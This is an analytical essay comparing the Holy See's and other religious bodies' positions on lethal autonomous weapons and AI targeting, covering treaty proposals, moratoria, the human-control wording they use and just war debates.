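Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then represented the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, set out the argument in May 2014 at the CCW's first meeting of experts on the subject. In the text that Vatican Radio published, he noted that the meeting had a mandate only for informal discussion. He argued that even a well-programmed machine could not truly replace a human being in decisions over life and death, because such decisions call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. He also objected to machines that could comply with the laws of war, because no person would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill.

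By 2021 the Holy See was trying to turn this objection into rules. It submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), to the Sixth Review Conference, which the treaty's member states hold about every five years to take stock. The Holy See cited the paper again in 2024. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, reported that in the same period the Holy See expressed disappointment at how little the Group of Governmental Experts had done to start negotiations on a "legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol.

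Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, asked governments at the UN General Assembly in September 2023 to pause autonomous weapons for long enough to negotiate an agreement, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Pope Francis went further in June 2024, when he urged G7 leaders in Italy to reconsider developing such weapons and "ultimately ban their use" (Kearney, 2024). He told them, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

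Archbishop Ettore Balestrero quoted that sentence to the Group of Governmental Experts two months later. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024) reported that he asked for a binding treaty, with a moratorium until it was ready, and lamented that new weapons are often tried out on real battlefields.

*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by the Vatican departments in January 2025, repeated Francis's appeal. It also argued that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so undermine the principle that war is a last resort in legitimate self-defence (no. 99), and it warned of a destabilising arms race.

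In May 2025 the Holy See's diplomats in New York supported a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons by 2026 (Holy See Mission, 2025), the deadline the UN Secretary-General had been pressing for. In October they compared these weapons to anti-personnel landmines, which anyone, including a civilian, can set off by accident. Although landmines contain no AI, the comparison is a good one because whoever buries a landmine does not choose its victim, and many governments had already agreed to ban landmines for the harm they do to civilians.

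Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the Holy See's call for a moratorium in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva that includes all the nuclear powers. He said the conference had for years been "held hostage to a stalemate". A month earlier, according to Crux (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the armed forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning, tactics and experiments.

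| Date | Who asked, and where | Words for the human role | Rule requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Gallagher, UN General Assembly | "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" | A pause long enough to negotiate an agreement |
| June 2024 | Pope Francis, G7 summit | "ever greater and proper human control" | An eventual ban on use |
| Aug 2024 | Balestrero, Group of Governmental Experts | "proper human control" | A binding treaty, and an immediate moratorium on development and use |
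| May 2025 | Holy See Mission, New York | "meaningful human control" | A treaty prohibiting the weapons by 2026 |
| Feb 2026 | Pacho, Conference on Disarmament | "human control and judgement" | An immediate moratorium on development and use |
| Nov 2026 | Working paper, CCW Seventh Review Conference | "effective and self-aware human agency" | A moratorium, and a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest |

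The terms for the human role differ in how much they require. A supervisor who watches forty drones on a screen and can recall any of them has oversight, at least formally, but it is harder to argue that this person exercises judgment over each attack. A government that wants a permissive rule would prefer "oversight" and could quote Gallagher in support. "Self-aware human agency" is the most demanding of these phrases because it implies that a person acts knowingly and deliberately, but it is also the least familiar to lawyers.

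### What the encyclical adds

Leo XIV discusses AI in warfare in nos. 197–200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wants military AI to meet "the most rigorous ethical constraints", a phrase that Human Rights Watch quoted the day after publication, and he calls some of his requirements "non-negotiable". In no. 198 he writes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable". That line appears at the top of the USCCB's guide *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), in which the American bishops describe moral judgment in war as an exclusively human domain.

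The pope's legal request is much less demanding. He asks for a "shared framework", which could be a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct or a set of military standards. A government that opposes any new treaty could therefore sign a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI and plausibly claim to have done what he asked.

The encyclical, the Holy See's strongest moral text, is less definite about law than its diplomats are. Catholics owe religious submission to the encyclical, but not to the working paper for a weapons conference that contains the request for a treaty. A Catholic senator could accept every moral claim in nos. 197–200 and still vote against ratifying a treaty because national rules would work better. The division makes some sense, since diplomats are better placed to choose a legal instrument. Leo also made the stronger request himself in October 2026,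 when he urged governments to move toward a ban (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*), but he did so in a post on X.

The encyclical is in one way broader than the treaty talks. Leo's concern in these paragraphs extends to "opaque or automated processes". The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, a draft on which governments had found only provisional consensus, covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

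That leaves out decision-support software. But if an officer cannot see why such software recommended bombing a particular house, the process is opaque, and the "or" in Leo's phrase means that opacity alone is enough for his objection to apply. A simple device that fires at anything crossing a beam of light is automated but not opaque, because anyone can understand how it works.

The phrase leaves several practical questions open. Leo gives no test for when a process becomes too opaque, and every large neural network is opaque to some degree, including one that only sharpens a blurred image for an analyst. It is also unclear how much a person must do before a process stops being automated, and whether a merely formal approval is enough. The phrase does not distinguish a gun that shoots down missiles from one that shoots at people, so a literal reading would condemn both.

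Operators also find it hard to overcome a targeting model's opacity at the moment of attack. Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that oversight has to cover a weapon's whole lifecycle. A model's errors often come from the examples its developers trained it on. If those examples included few farmers carrying tools, the model may mistake a spade for a rifle. An operator who sees only a red box around a figure has no way to know this, so someone would have had to check the training data months earlier.

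### What the working paper would prohibit

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, dates the Holy See's working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, to 19 November, the day before the conference closed. The working paper therefore probably served more as a statement of position than as a draft for delegates to negotiate.

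The Holy See took as its starting point the final report that the Group of Governmental Experts had adopted on 3 September, and argued that it was time to turn what governments had learned into a concrete framework. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the proposal has two levels. Governments would observe a moratorium at once, while they negotiate. The negotiations would then produce a binding instrument that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates all the others. In the English wording quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the prohibition would cover two groups:

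- systems that "target human beings";
- systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

A sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a strip of land would be illegal under the first heading, as would a small drone that searches for and attacks people in uniform. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a warship far out at sea would probably remain legal but regulated, because the missiles carry no people and little else is nearby.

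A drone that searches for tanks is harder to classify. Its software looks for a vehicle, so in one sense it does not target people. But tanks usually have crews, and whoever launches the drone expects them to die, so their deaths would not be "accidental" either. A military lawyer could conclude that neither prohibition covers the drone, which seems an odd result for a proposal meant to stop machines from choosing to take human life. The treaty's drafters would have to say whether targeting a crewed vehicle counts as targeting the people in it.

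The Holy See's rule on accidental casualties is stricter than the existing law of war. Existing law allows an army to carry out an attack that it expects to kill some civilians, as long as the deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a commander fires an ordinary missile at an ammunition depot and expects one passer-by to die, the attack may be lawful. The Holy See's wording would prohibit firing an autonomous missile with the same expected result. In effect, autonomous weapons could be used only where no civilian deaths are expected, so machines would not have to weigh lives against military advantage.

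In a working paper for the expert group's final session in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended a similar two-part scheme, prohibiting systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting the others to military objectives by nature. That legal term covers things that are military in themselves, such as a missile launcher, but not a school where soldiers are sleeping. An inspector could check a weapon against the ICRC's restriction by looking at its stored list of targets. The Holy See's rule protects bystanders more fully but is harder to verify, because it depends on where and when someone uses the weapon. The same missile might endanger nobody in a desert but dozens of people in a town.

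The proposal is narrower than what the Holy See had requested eighteen months earlier. In May 2025 its diplomats in New York supported prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons as a class, while the 2026 paper leaves some of them legal. The weapons it would still permit are those least likely to kill anyone, so the Holy See may not have changed its mind about killing. The narrower proposal brings the Holy See closer to other governments. By May 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument "prohibiting or regulating" autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, and many of them would presumably reject a treaty that banned their ships' missile defences.

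As worded, the moratorium is broader than the ban that would replace it, because it covers the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons in general. If the expert group's definition applied, a navy would have to switch its missile defences to manual during the talks and could switch them back only once the treaty allowed it, which few navies would accept. An exception for defences against unmanned objects would remove most of the difficulty and fit the Holy See's own reasoning.

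A country under attack has a more serious objection to the moratorium, because it could not easily tell whether its enemy was respecting it. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and manufacturers have responded with software that keeps a drone on course after it loses contact. If the pilot chose a particular vehicle as the target before losing contact, the software only finishes the flight, but a drone that looks for a new target by itself is an autonomous weapon. The two drones look the same from outside, and one software update can turn the first into the second.

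### An international organisation for AI

The Holy See's answer to the problem of checking is an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which its diplomats proposed in 2021 and revived in the 2026 working paper. According to InfoVaticana, it would supervise the development of autonomous weapons. In 2023, Gallagher emphasised a different task, saying that such an organisation should help countries exchange science and technology for peaceful uses and promote "the common good and integral human development".

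The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, already combines similar tasks for nuclear technology. It helps countries with reactors and medical isotopes, and its inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Countries accept inspection partly because they get this help in return. An AI organisation built this way could appeal to poorer countries that have no advanced AI industry and fear being shut out of the technology.

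Inspection would be much harder for autonomous weapons than for uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Software can be copied in seconds, and the code that lets a drone follow a cyclist for a sports film is similar to the code that lets it follow a soldier. Inspectors might get further with things they can see and count, such as warheads fitted to drones, records of test flights, or logs showing when an operator approved an attack, but armies keep all of these secret.

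The Holy See has said what the organisation would be for, but not how it would work. To judge whether it could enforce a treaty, a government would want to know whether its inspectors could enter a weapons factory uninvited, and what would happen to a country that refused them. Still, the organisation is the only part of the Holy See's position that gives anyone the job of checking compliance. Without such a body, the encyclical's requirements, the moratorium and the ban would all depend on governments' reports about themselves.

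### Why the laws of war seem to need a human

The Holy See bases much of its case on two rules that apply to every attack under humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military targets from civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

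Applying the laws of war takes more than recognising objects. It is illegal to shoot a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, even though he wears the same uniform as before. A wounded fighter may still be dangerous if he is crawling toward a weapon, but may not be if he is crawling toward a comrade. To judge proportionality, a commander must compare things that have no common unit, such as a bridge that an enemy column will need tomorrow and a family living beside it. The treaties give no formula for this comparison, so the law relies on what a reasonable commander would decide.

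According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See argues in the 2026 paper that applying these rules requires irreplaceable human virtues that no machine can exercise. As Payne reports it, the reasoning is that machines can only calculate, and no calculation can amount to moral judgment, which involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising other people as persons. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* makes the even stronger claim that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law".

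The Holy See's position mixes two claims. The first is a prediction that machines will get decisions about lethal force wrong, which better technology could refute. Software that could not tell a spade from a rifle in 2014 may do so reliably now, and AI systems have since mastered many tasks that people once thought required human understanding. The second claim is that a machine's output is not a moral judgment, even when it matches what a wise commander would have decided. Greater accuracy cannot refute this claim, because it concerns what kind of thing is deciding.

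Tomasi relied on the second claim in 2014, which is why his argument remains persuasive. If a program predicted jury verdicts with 99% accuracy, most people would still object to sending a defendant to prison on its prediction alone, because they think a person should hear the case and be answerable for the sentence. The objection is stronger for killing, which is graver than imprisonment and leaves the person no chance to appeal.

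International law does not clearly support this view. Humanitarian law can be read as requiring only that attacks distinguish military from civilian targets and be proportionate, however a commander achieves this. A commander who launches a reliable weapon in a suitable place has arguably made the judgment in advance, much as an artillery officer does before firing at a target out of sight. The Holy See needs a new treaty partly because existing law does not plainly forbid what the Holy See considers wrong. A further problem is who should answer when the commander's advance judgment proves mistaken, which is one reason Leo wants people to be able to trace responsibility.

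### Precision and vengeance

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also make poor judgments in combat. They get tired and frightened, and some take indiscriminate revenge for dead friends. A machine feels no hatred and does not need to fire first to save its own life, so its programmers can make it wait until a threat is certain. Sensors and software may also place a small warhead more precisely than a frightened soldier can aim a machine gun. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots might obey the laws of war better than people do. If he is right, banning these weapons will lead to more civilian deaths.

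The Catholic bishops of England and Wales grant that machines may be more precise and less vengeful than soldiers, but they do not think this is enough reason to hand over the decision. They are right to grant it, because a case against autonomous weapons that depended on their being clumsy would fail once the weapons improved.

Part of the reply is that a weapon that feels no anger also feels no mercy. Tomasi pointed out that most people are reluctant to kill, and that this reluctance sometimes leads to mercy in battle. A soldier may hold fire because an enemy looks about fifteen, and soldiers have refused orders to massacre civilians. An autonomous weapon would carry out such an order as readily as any other, so a vengeful commander would need far fewer people to consent. The vengeance would then come from the person who wrote the target description, and the weapon's precision would make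 it more effective.

Another reply is that weapons that kill fewer civilians in each war can still kill more overall if they make wars more common. Pacho warned in February 2026 that using machines as combatants removes the burden of responsibility, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict". A government that risks no soldiers of its own has less to explain to voters. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in each war by a third but made wars twice as common, total civilian deaths would rise by a third. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

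The Holy See also warned in the 2026 paper of "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" that could cause rapid escalation. For example, one side's drones might classify a sudden turn by the other side's drones as the start of an attack and fire, and the other side's software would respond to the shots. Each system might work as designed, and the two countries could still be in a serious battle before any officer understood what was happening. Testing a weapon alone would not reveal this risk, and no army can test its software against its enemy's.

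These replies are persuasive against fully independent weapons used on a large scale, but weaker against a narrow use that evidence showed would lead to fewer deaths. In that case, the Holy See would have to argue that keeping the decision with a human being justifies more deaths. It could defend that position, as many people defend a ban on torture even where torture might save lives, but the harm would fall on civilians who had not been asked.

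The fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is a soldier who has the same sensors and software but must still approve the attack. He keeps most of the gain in precision and can use the machine's cautious recommendations to check his own anger, but he cannot match its speed. Speed matters most against missiles and other unmanned objects, uses that the 2026 proposal would mostly regulate rather than prohibit.

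### Is just war theory "outdated"?

Leo caused a separate dispute by calling just war theory "outdated" in no. 192 of the encyclical. The theory goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas and sets conditions under which a war can be morally permissible. The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, allows a war of defence only if the aggressor is doing lasting and grave damage, other means have failed, there is a serious prospect of success, and the fighting will not cause evils worse than the one it removes.

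The Trump administration had recently invoked just war theory, and Leo had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran and the use of religion to justify it, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Gulf Today, *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). Leo's remark was blunter than Francis's position, but not a complete break with it. Francis had written in his 2020 encyclical, *Fratelli Tutti*, that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria to speak of a "just war".

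Catholics who defend just war theory have a strong case. The theory was meant to restrain rulers by requiring them to show that a war meets every condition, and most wars do not. If the Church drops the test because politicians misuse it, critics lose a standard they could hold politicians to. A country facing invasion also needs to know whether it may fight back, and a general condemnation of war gives it no guidance. The Vatican departments had themselves relied on one of the theory's conditions only sixteen months before the encyclical, when they objected that autonomous weapons undermine the principle of war as a last resort.

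Those who agree with Leo can answer that the theory's conditions assumed a kind of war that hardly exists now. It is hard to promise that harm will stay proportionate when weapons can destroy cities and an exchange between automated systems may move too fast for the people in charge to control. They can also point out that governments apply the test to themselves and almost always find that they have passed. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the encyclical in Sofia in the week of the Geneva conference, confirmed that Leo regards the theory as superseded. He also defended human responsibility for the military use of AI in that talk.

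The Holy See can still appeal to distinction and proportionality, even though both have roots in the just war tradition, because that tradition has always separated the question of whether to go to war from the question of how to fight. Modern humanitarian law does the same, and binds an aggressor and a defender equally. A person can believe that no modern war is just and still insist that soldiers spare civilians in the wars that happen. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, takes a compatible view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, crediting the encyclical with updating and anchoring international norms, including the laws of war.

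The Holy See's diplomats kept the dispute over whether any war can be right out of the treaty talks. As InfoVaticana observes, the Holy See did not use its working paper to question the legality of armed defence and argued from humanitarian law alone. That was prudent for two reasons. A government that considers its own defence just would have little reason to accept weapons rules that required it to think otherwise, and the case for keeping a person in charge of killing does not depend on settling the dispute.

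## How other religious bodies treat autonomous weapons

Like the Holy See, many churches and Buddhist groups want governments to ban autonomous weapons. Some would ban every fully autonomous weapon, and others only those that attack people. The World Council of Churches (WCC) has also signed a demand covering software that helps officers choose targets. American evangelicals and several Jewish writers accept more military AI, provided humans stay responsible for killing.

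### A ban in advance

The World Council of Churches (WCC) traces its position to its 2013 assembly in Busan, South Korea. In 2015, the WCC recalled that the assembly had recommended that governments support a pre-emptive ban on drones and other robotic weapons that "select and strike targets without human intervention". A pre-emptive ban forbids a weapon before armies bring it into general use. Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers pre-emptively.

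In 2015 the WCC asked religious leaders to sign an interfaith declaration issued by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Pax Christi International. Archbishop Desmond Tutu of South Africa and Archbishop Antje Jackelén of the Church of Sweden signed it, as did members of the WCC's international affairs commission from several countries, including Russia, the United States and Jordan. The Russian member's signature did not commit any church in Russia or the Russian government.

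In a 2019 minute, the executive committee gave member churches the job of lobbying for a ban. To help them, the council then published *Killer Robots*, a 22-page campaign guide, in six languages. In it, Philpot-Nissen urges Christians to press for a pre-emptive ban on the weapons' development. The United Church of Canada quotes from the foreword, in which Christopher Cocksworth, Bishop of Coventry, called the weapons "a futile and sinister attempt to sanitize war".

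The word "pre-emptive" was already partly out of date. In the same article, the United Church told its members that fully autonomous weapons exist, and cited a report that Israel, Russia, South Korea and Turkey had deployed weapons with autonomous capabilities. Jerry Pillay, the WCC's general secretary, still described the campaign's goal as a pre-emptive ban in 2026. The term fits weapons that armies have not yet built, such as large swarms that hunt people across a city. For weapons that already exist, the WCC is now asking for disarmament, which armies will accept less readily than a ban on weapons they have never owned.

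The term "fully autonomous" can also be unclear. The United Church explains that such weapons have no human-operated "kill switch". A manufacturer could avoid that definition by adding a recall button to a drone, even if the drone selected and attacked people without human approval. The Busan wording is harder to evade because an operator who only watches an attack has not intervened in it.

The joint statement of February 2021 by the WCC, Pax Christi Northern California and Soka Gakkai International, the lay Buddhist organisation, warns that governments could use fully autonomous weapons for policing and border control as well as war (Ekklesia, 2021). *Stop Killer Robots*, from the New Zealand aid agency Christian World Service, likewise warns that police forces could readily adapt them. The CCW governs armed conflict, so a new protocol there would not by itself stop a police force from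 buying an armed drone that picks its own targets. The signatories of the 2021 statement would need national laws or a different treaty to get everything they asked for.

### Banning weapons that target people

By 2023, the interfaith campaigners were asking governments to ban only those autonomous systems that target people or that nobody can use "with meaningful human control", and to regulate weapons with limited autonomy so that people keep meaningful control over them. Both requests appear in the World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023), whose endorsers included Christian World Service and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist group.

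The second half of that ban also covers weapons aimed at objects. For example, a drone might search a large area for trucks for two days, out of radio contact. It would not target people, but whoever launched it could not know what would be near a truck when it struck. The 2023 signatories could call for a ban on such a drone for that reason alone.

The World Council of Churches' *WCC joins other organizations in interfaith statement* (2023) traces the statement to a meeting on "digital dehumanisation" in Costa Rica that February. This was the campaigners' main objection, and they described it as reducing people to data points on which others base decisions. An autonomous weapon does this literally, because its software compares a stored pattern with a body shape, a face or a phone signal, and the weapon attacks if the match is close enough.

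Religious campaigners often combine the objection that autonomous weapons dehumanise people with one about bias. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International told an interfaith meeting at the UN in August 2024 that algorithmic bias would have lethal consequences for marginalised groups. If developers train a system mostly on images of fighters from one ethnic group, it may learn to treat members of that group as suspects. Better data could reduce this error, but even an unbiased weapon would match people to a pattern before killing them, so the campaigners' case for a permanent ban rests on dehumanisation.

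Soka Gakkai International makes the fullest Buddhist argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement issued on 23 July 2026, four months before the CCW's review conference. The organisation asked for a binding treaty with a ban on weapons designed to target human beings as a "key pillar". It backed a similar proposal the ICRC had made in March and quoted Leo XIV's encyclical with approval.

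The organisation's reasoning draws on its president, Daisaku Ikeda, who died in 2023. Ikeda wrote in 2019 that remote warfare already separates attackers physically from their targets, and that autonomous weapons would add an "ethical disconnect" by removing the person who starts the attack from the combat itself. He thought this would make soldiers less likely to recognise an enemy as a fellow human being and hold back, and would leave nobody to feel remorse afterwards. He saw remorse as one of the things that move former enemies to rebuild peaceful relations.

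The point about remorse extends the Holy See's argument about mercy from the fighting to the peace that follows, but it is hard to test. Artillery crews and bomber pilots also killed people they never saw, and some of their countries later reconciled with their enemies. The commander of an autonomous weapon may never even learn whom it killed, but this could be only a difference of degree.

Soka Gakkai International also responded to governments that defend autonomous weapons as more precise, asking whether they would find the weapons acceptable if another country used them against their own people. The question is a good test of a government's sincerity, but people would also object to an enemy shelling their city with ordinary artillery. A fairer question is which weapon civilians would prefer the enemy to use, and some might choose the more precise one.

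Two other speakers at the August 2024 meeting, which the World Council of Churches hosted alongside a session of the Group of Governmental Experts, were less definite about what to forbid and named no particular class of weapon. Simin Fahandej, who represents the Bahá'í International Community at the UN in Geneva, asked how religious traditions could combine their wisdom to build a framework for new technology. Raza Shah Khan, who runs a peace organisation in Pakistan and was one of the speakers on Islam, said that autonomous weapons cannot understand the value of life and called for a legally binding instrument.

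Khan argued as a campaigner and did not issue a legal ruling. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's general conditions for AI could support arguments for or against autonomous weapons. A jurist could argue that a drone that hunts people violates the condition on security, while a defence ministry could reply that the drone protects the nation.

### Software that chooses targets

In June 2026, the WCC joined a civil society statement that goes much further than its own campaign. The statement, published as Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), calls on states to stop using AI tools, including large language models, in military targeting, and to stop selling or exporting decision-support systems for the kill chain. The signatories reject the idea that a "human in the loop" can currently solve the problem, and they insist that the decision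 to kill must never consist of "purely accepting or rejecting the recommendations of AI systems".

Peter Prove, who directs the WCC's international affairs commission, gave a narrower reason for signing. He told Independent Catholic News that weapons able to operate without meaningful human control raise one of AI's hardest moral issues, and that this was why the council had long sought a ban on killer robots and was now joining the appeal. But a ban on killer robots would not cover a bomb that a pilot drops on a target from a list an officer has approved. By signing, the council endorsed a broader demand that is not in its 2013 and 2019 texts. A member church can cite the council's signature when lobbying for that demand, though no assembly has voted for it.

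The signatories point to the war with Iran, where the United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That rate shows how fast a modern campaign can go, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams work at once. The signatories acknowledge that much remains unclear about AI's exact role in the strikes.

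Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains why human approval can fail even when an officer takes the job seriously. It names automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own doubts, and the difficulty of seeing how a machine-learning system reaches its results. It also warns that officers may treat a statistical probability as a legal assessment. An officer cannot learn from a score of 87% whether the man in the house has surrendered or who else lives there.

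Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, agree that many oversight arrangements satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement only in name. They add political causes, such as commanders' incentives and resistance to accountability. But they say the main failure is one of governance, not technology, which implies that better rules could help. The joint statement's signatories, by contrast, argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm.

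The evidence supports a halt to rapid, poorly checked targeting better than it supports the claim that no procedure could work. An army could give each target an hour of review by a lawyer and an analyst who had not seen the software's score, which might catch more mistakes than an all-human process. The signatories' best reply is that armies buy this software for its speed and would not follow such a rule in a war. They also leave some room for change by describing meaningful control as impossible for these technologies "in their current form".

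### The evangelical statement and just war

American evangelical leaders took a more permissive view in their 2019 statement of principles. The Southern Baptists' ethics commission, the ERLC, includes part of Article 10, on war, in a summary. The signatories affirm that "love of neighbor and the principles of just war" should govern the use of AI in warfare, and deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI".

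The signatories ask how armies should use AI in war, so they accept that armies may use it. Christianity Today's *Google Employees Protest AI Weapons. Christians Might Too* gives a reason an evangelical might accept this too. Under just war theory, the only just causes for war are to protect peace and to punish the wicked, and a just army may not use indiscriminate force. AI that makes long-range missiles and drones more accurate could help an army meet that standard by preventing accidental killings. The article also discusses keeping a human in the loop.

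As in Article 3 of the same statement, much depends on the word "can". If nobody can delegate culpability, a commander is to blame for anyone his autonomous drone kills, but he may still launch it. A stricter reader would focus on "agency" and object that a drone that selects its own targets makes a choice that belongs to a human. Two Southern Baptist officers could disagree on this and both believe they were following the statement.

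The evangelical and interfaith statements also differ on domestic security. Article 9 of the evangelical statement affirms that AI has legitimate uses in policing, intelligence and surveillance, but rejects using it to dehumanise people. The 2021 interfaith statement also opposes dehumanisation, but treats policing as one of the dangers.

### Jewish law and self-defence

In the Conservative movement's 2019 responsum, Nevins opposes autonomous weapons that target humans, but not those that attack inanimate things such as mines, missiles and sensors. He wants the laws of war to ban fully autonomous systems from attacking people without "specific human permission".

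Nevins starts his argument from self-defence. The Talmud teaches that if someone comes to kill you, you should rise early and kill him first, and Jewish law lets a defender kill a pursuer without warning. But the defender must use the least force that will work, and is liable for the death if he kills an attacker he could have stopped by wounding. The Bible's example is David, who spared his pursuer Saul when he had the chance to kill him. Each killing therefore requires a judgment about the particular attacker and danger, and Nevins rules that people must not give a machine the authority to make that judgment.

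Nevins takes seriously the strategists' warning to armies that keeping a human in the loop on every lethal action would put their side at a disadvantage. But he argues that if the pressure of war makes humans unlikely to keep control once an army owns these weapons, that is a reason not to have weapons that target humans at all. As a fallback for armies that already have partly autonomous systems, he suggests keeping operators on duty around the clock to authorise lethal attacks.

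Nevins's wording varies on whether a human must approve each attack. "Specific human permission" seems to require this. Elsewhere he forbids lethal force "without human direction", and a commander could claim to have given direction by choosing the area and the type of target. Nevins probably intended the stricter reading, since he also writes that humans must "authorize lethal actions".

In *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), the scholar Nadav Berman distinguishes fixed defensive systems, such as surface-to-air missiles and land mines, from offensive systems with humans out of the loop. He thinks the defensive systems are probably "permissible and even obligatory" under the principle of self-defence, but that the offensive ones pose a serious dilemma in Jewish law.

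Nevins's rule and Berman's differ on land mines, because land mines kill people. The same difference would apply to border robots. South Korea and Israel have used armed robots to guard their borders, with a human operator in overall control. If an army let such a robot fire by itself at anyone who crossed the border, Nevins's rule would forbid it because it attacks humans, but Berman's exception would seem to cover it because it stays in one place and defends territory. The Holy See's diplomats, who condemned autonomous weapons by comparing them to land mines, would side with Nevins.

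Berman is a former Israeli tank commander and not a pacifist. His case against offensive autonomous weapons relies partly on Genesis 9:6, which prescribes that a murderer's blood be shed "by humans". On this reading, even a justified killing needs a human to carry it out and answer for it. He finds a similar principle in the rules for slaughtering animals, since Jewish law still requires a human slaughterer while some European countries are moving toward automation. It would be strange to require a person's direct involvement in killing a cow but not in killing an enemy soldier. The analogy is limited because ritual slaughter is a religious procedure and battle is not, but it shows that Jewish law has long regulated who does the killing as well as whether it is allowed.

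Berman also wrote in 2020 that Israelis hardly discussed the problem. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham does discuss it, in *And you shall be like God, knowing good and evil*, and he disagrees with Berman. Abraham argues that most of the dread of autonomous weapons comes from a phobia of losing human sovereignty rather than from sober calculation. He accepts regulation but sees no reason to assume that machines are inherently worse than people, and he expects that they will sometimes be better. Nevins had considered a version of this argument, in which weapons that behaved more morally than soldiers might become mandatory. He rejected it because he does not regard a machine as a moral agent, however well it performs.

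Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare*, an essay in a Jewish journal, considers a strike against Hamas leaders. It imagines a drone system that estimates the chance of success, the harm to bystanders and the likely public outrage, and then decides whether to fire. No political leader would have to decide at the last minute. The essay grants that the system's decision might be no worse than a leader's, and perhaps better, but concludes that the broad use of such weapons would be "a terrible moral mistake". The word "broad" leaves open whether an exceptional use could be right.

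### Three systems compared

Three imaginary systems show how far these positions differ in practice:

- **A hunting drone.** An officer launches a small drone over a district. It looks for people in enemy uniform and attacks each one it finds, without asking anyone.
- **A missile defence.** A radar on a warship detects an incoming missile by its speed and path. The system fires an interceptor automatically, because a crew member would be too slow.
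- **A target list.** Software names 200 suspected fighters and their homes. An officer spends twenty seconds on each name and approves nearly all of them in just over an hour. Pilots then bomb the houses.

| Position | Hunting drone | Missile defence | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCC assembly, 2013 | Banned | Banned if read literally | Not covered |
| Interfaith statement, 2023 | Banned | Regulated | Not covered by the ban |
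| Soka Gakkai International, July 2026 | Banned | Regulated | Unclear |
| Joint civil society statement, June 2026 | Halted | Unclear | Halted |
| Evangelical Article 10, 2019 | Depends on the meaning of "agency" | Allowed | Allowed if the attacks meet just war principles |
| Conservative Jewish responsum, 2019 | Forbidden | Allowed | Formally allowed, but hard to justify |
| Berman, 2020 | A serious problem | Allowed, perhaps required | Not covered |
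| Holy See, 2026 | Prohibited | Probably regulated | Outside the proposed ban, but contrary to the encyclical if the software is opaque |

Almost everyone would forbid the hunting drone. The disagreement over the warship's missile defence is mostly an accident of wording. The WCC's Busan assembly asked for a ban on robotic weapons that strike "targets", which would include incoming missiles. Yet in 2015 Jonathan Frerichs, who worked on disarmament for the WCC, described the same policy as a ban on weapons "capable of targeting and killing human beings on their own", which would allow the missile defence. The choice of wording in a treaty would matter a great deal to a navy, and the churches probably meant Frerichs's version.

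The joint statement of June 2026 is ambiguous about the warship for a different reason. Its signatories want states to stop using AI tools in military targeting, with no exception for unmanned targets. Many missile defences follow fixed rules about speed and direction, so some people would not call them AI. A newer system that learned to recognise missiles from examples would fall under the demand, even though it does the same job.

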